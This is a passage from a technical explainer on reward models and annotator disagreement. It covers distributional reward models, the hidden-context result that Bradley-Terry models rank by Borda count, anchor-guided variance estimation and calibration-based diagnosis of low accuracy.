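The last two rows are Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models, which predict a range of opinion instead of one score. The first treats the value of a response as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference in value between two responses then follows

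$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right),$$

where $\rho$ allows for annotators who judge similar responses alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' actual labels.

Suppose the two responses in a pair have the same mean. If their difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% significant preferences for each response. An ordinary reward model would give a score difference of zero in both cases.

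The other model predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It classifies a response as divisive if it predicts many 1s and many 5s.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.16 over standard reward models, with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of this gain comes from the standard models scoring below chance. On MultiPref, treating a *large* score difference as the sign of disagreement would raise the AUROC of the model trained on every label from 0.438 to 0.562 without retraining. At an AUROC of 0.65, the detector still errs about a third of the time when ranking a pair that annotators disagree on against one they agree on.

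Such a detector is more useful for finding pairs that people should check. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' responses, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. A developer could remove such prompts or report them separately.

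### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model can't distinguish disagreement between annotators from conflict between guidelines if its input identifies neither the annotator nor the guideline. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that it beats another response, averaged over all alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a fully flexible model and comparisons between randomly chosen responses.

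The result can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of the labels for the three answers to the question about stopping an antidepressant follow InstructGPT's training order (full, hedged, refusal) and 40% follow its evaluation order (hedged, refusal, full).

| Response | Beats full | Beats hedged | Beats refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
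| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the hedged answer first, although 60% of labels prefer the full answer to the hedged one. Its accuracy across the three pairs is 67%, while a model that matched the majority on every pair would get 73%. More labels of the same kind would not raise its accuracy to 73%. With only two responses to a prompt, the Borda count and the majority give the same ranking, so the problem arises when a model compares more responses or generalises across prompts.

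Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested a real conflict, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the models could largely avoid the conflict by distinguishing the types of prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective.

If each guideline comes with its own kind of prompt, a reward model that is given the guideline can learn to recognise the prompts and never use the guideline. To prevent this, the training data need to include similar pairs labelled under different guidelines.

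A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels matched 49.5% of the helpfulness labels, no better than guessing. One trained only on the helpfulness labels matched 72.6%, but it preferred the harmful response in 52% of 187 pairs where a trick prompt had worked on one chatbot but not the other. A model trained on both sets of labels matched 68.2% of the helpfulness labels and preferred the harmful response in 25% of those pairs.

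To detect the conflict, the researchers trained models that predict a distribution of value for each response. They then calculated

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the predicted means}}{\text{variance of the predicted means}+\text{average predicted variance}}.$$

A low $r^2$ means that much of the variation in value comes from information the model isn't given. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. For a second type of model, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

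The method therefore detected a conflict without information about which label followed which objective. It doesn't identify the cause, because random errors and differences in taste also lower $r^2$. The helpfulness labels had an $r^2$ of 0.63 with one type of model, and the mixed labels had 0.53 with the other. A single value of $r^2$ can't show that a dataset mixes guidelines. A clear drop in $r^2$ when two datasets are combined is better evidence, provided the type of model stays the same.

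Using the predicted spread can also make a reward model's rankings more cautious. When the researchers ranked responses by the first percentile of the predicted distribution, a pessimistic estimate, the second type of model ranked the harmful response higher in 13% of the trick pairs instead of 32%. Its accuracy on the helpfulness labels stayed at 66.2%.

### Fixing the scale of the spread

Pairwise labels alone do not determine how large a reward model's standard deviations are. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a standard deviation of 2 in one reward model can mean the same as a standard deviation of 1 in another.

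*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves this with two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, which divide responses into bad, normal and good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response exceeds each threshold, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgements put a response above the lower threshold and 16% above the upper one. The mean is then 0 and the standard deviation about 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2.

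The paper compares 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without these anchor labels. The table shows accuracy when DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the anchors.

| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE crowd votes | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE crowd votes | 60.9% | 61.4% |

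The mathematics is sound, but the experiments are weak evidence that the model measures human disagreement. The anchor labels came from language models or from another reward model, whose scores the researchers divided at two thresholds, so they contain no information about how far people differ. The large gains on RewardBench and the small changes on crowd votes suggest that the model mainly learned the stronger model's standard of quality. Collecting anchor labels from several people per response would be a better test.

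### Using a predicted spread to explain a low score

Predicting how much annotators disagree doesn't make accuracies under different guidelines comparable, because the prediction describes disagreement among the people who labelled the source dataset. If almost all of them preferred the short answer about rice, the model will correctly predict near-unanimity, but this won't show that a completeness guideline reverses the label.

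A reward model's predicted probabilities can help explain a low score. If they are well calibrated, the model's expected accuracy is the average probability it gives to the response it ranks higher. If that average is 72% on a target dataset but the measured accuracy is 60%, predicted disagreement can't account for the 12-point gap. Either the labels follow a different rule from the one the model learned, the target annotators disagree more than predicted, or the model is overconfident on unfamiliar text.

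Dataset makers can support this work by publishing each annotator's label, along with an anonymous annotator ID and the version of the guideline in use at the time. This may take little extra work. The individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already existed when Zhang and colleagues began their study, but only the merged labels were public.
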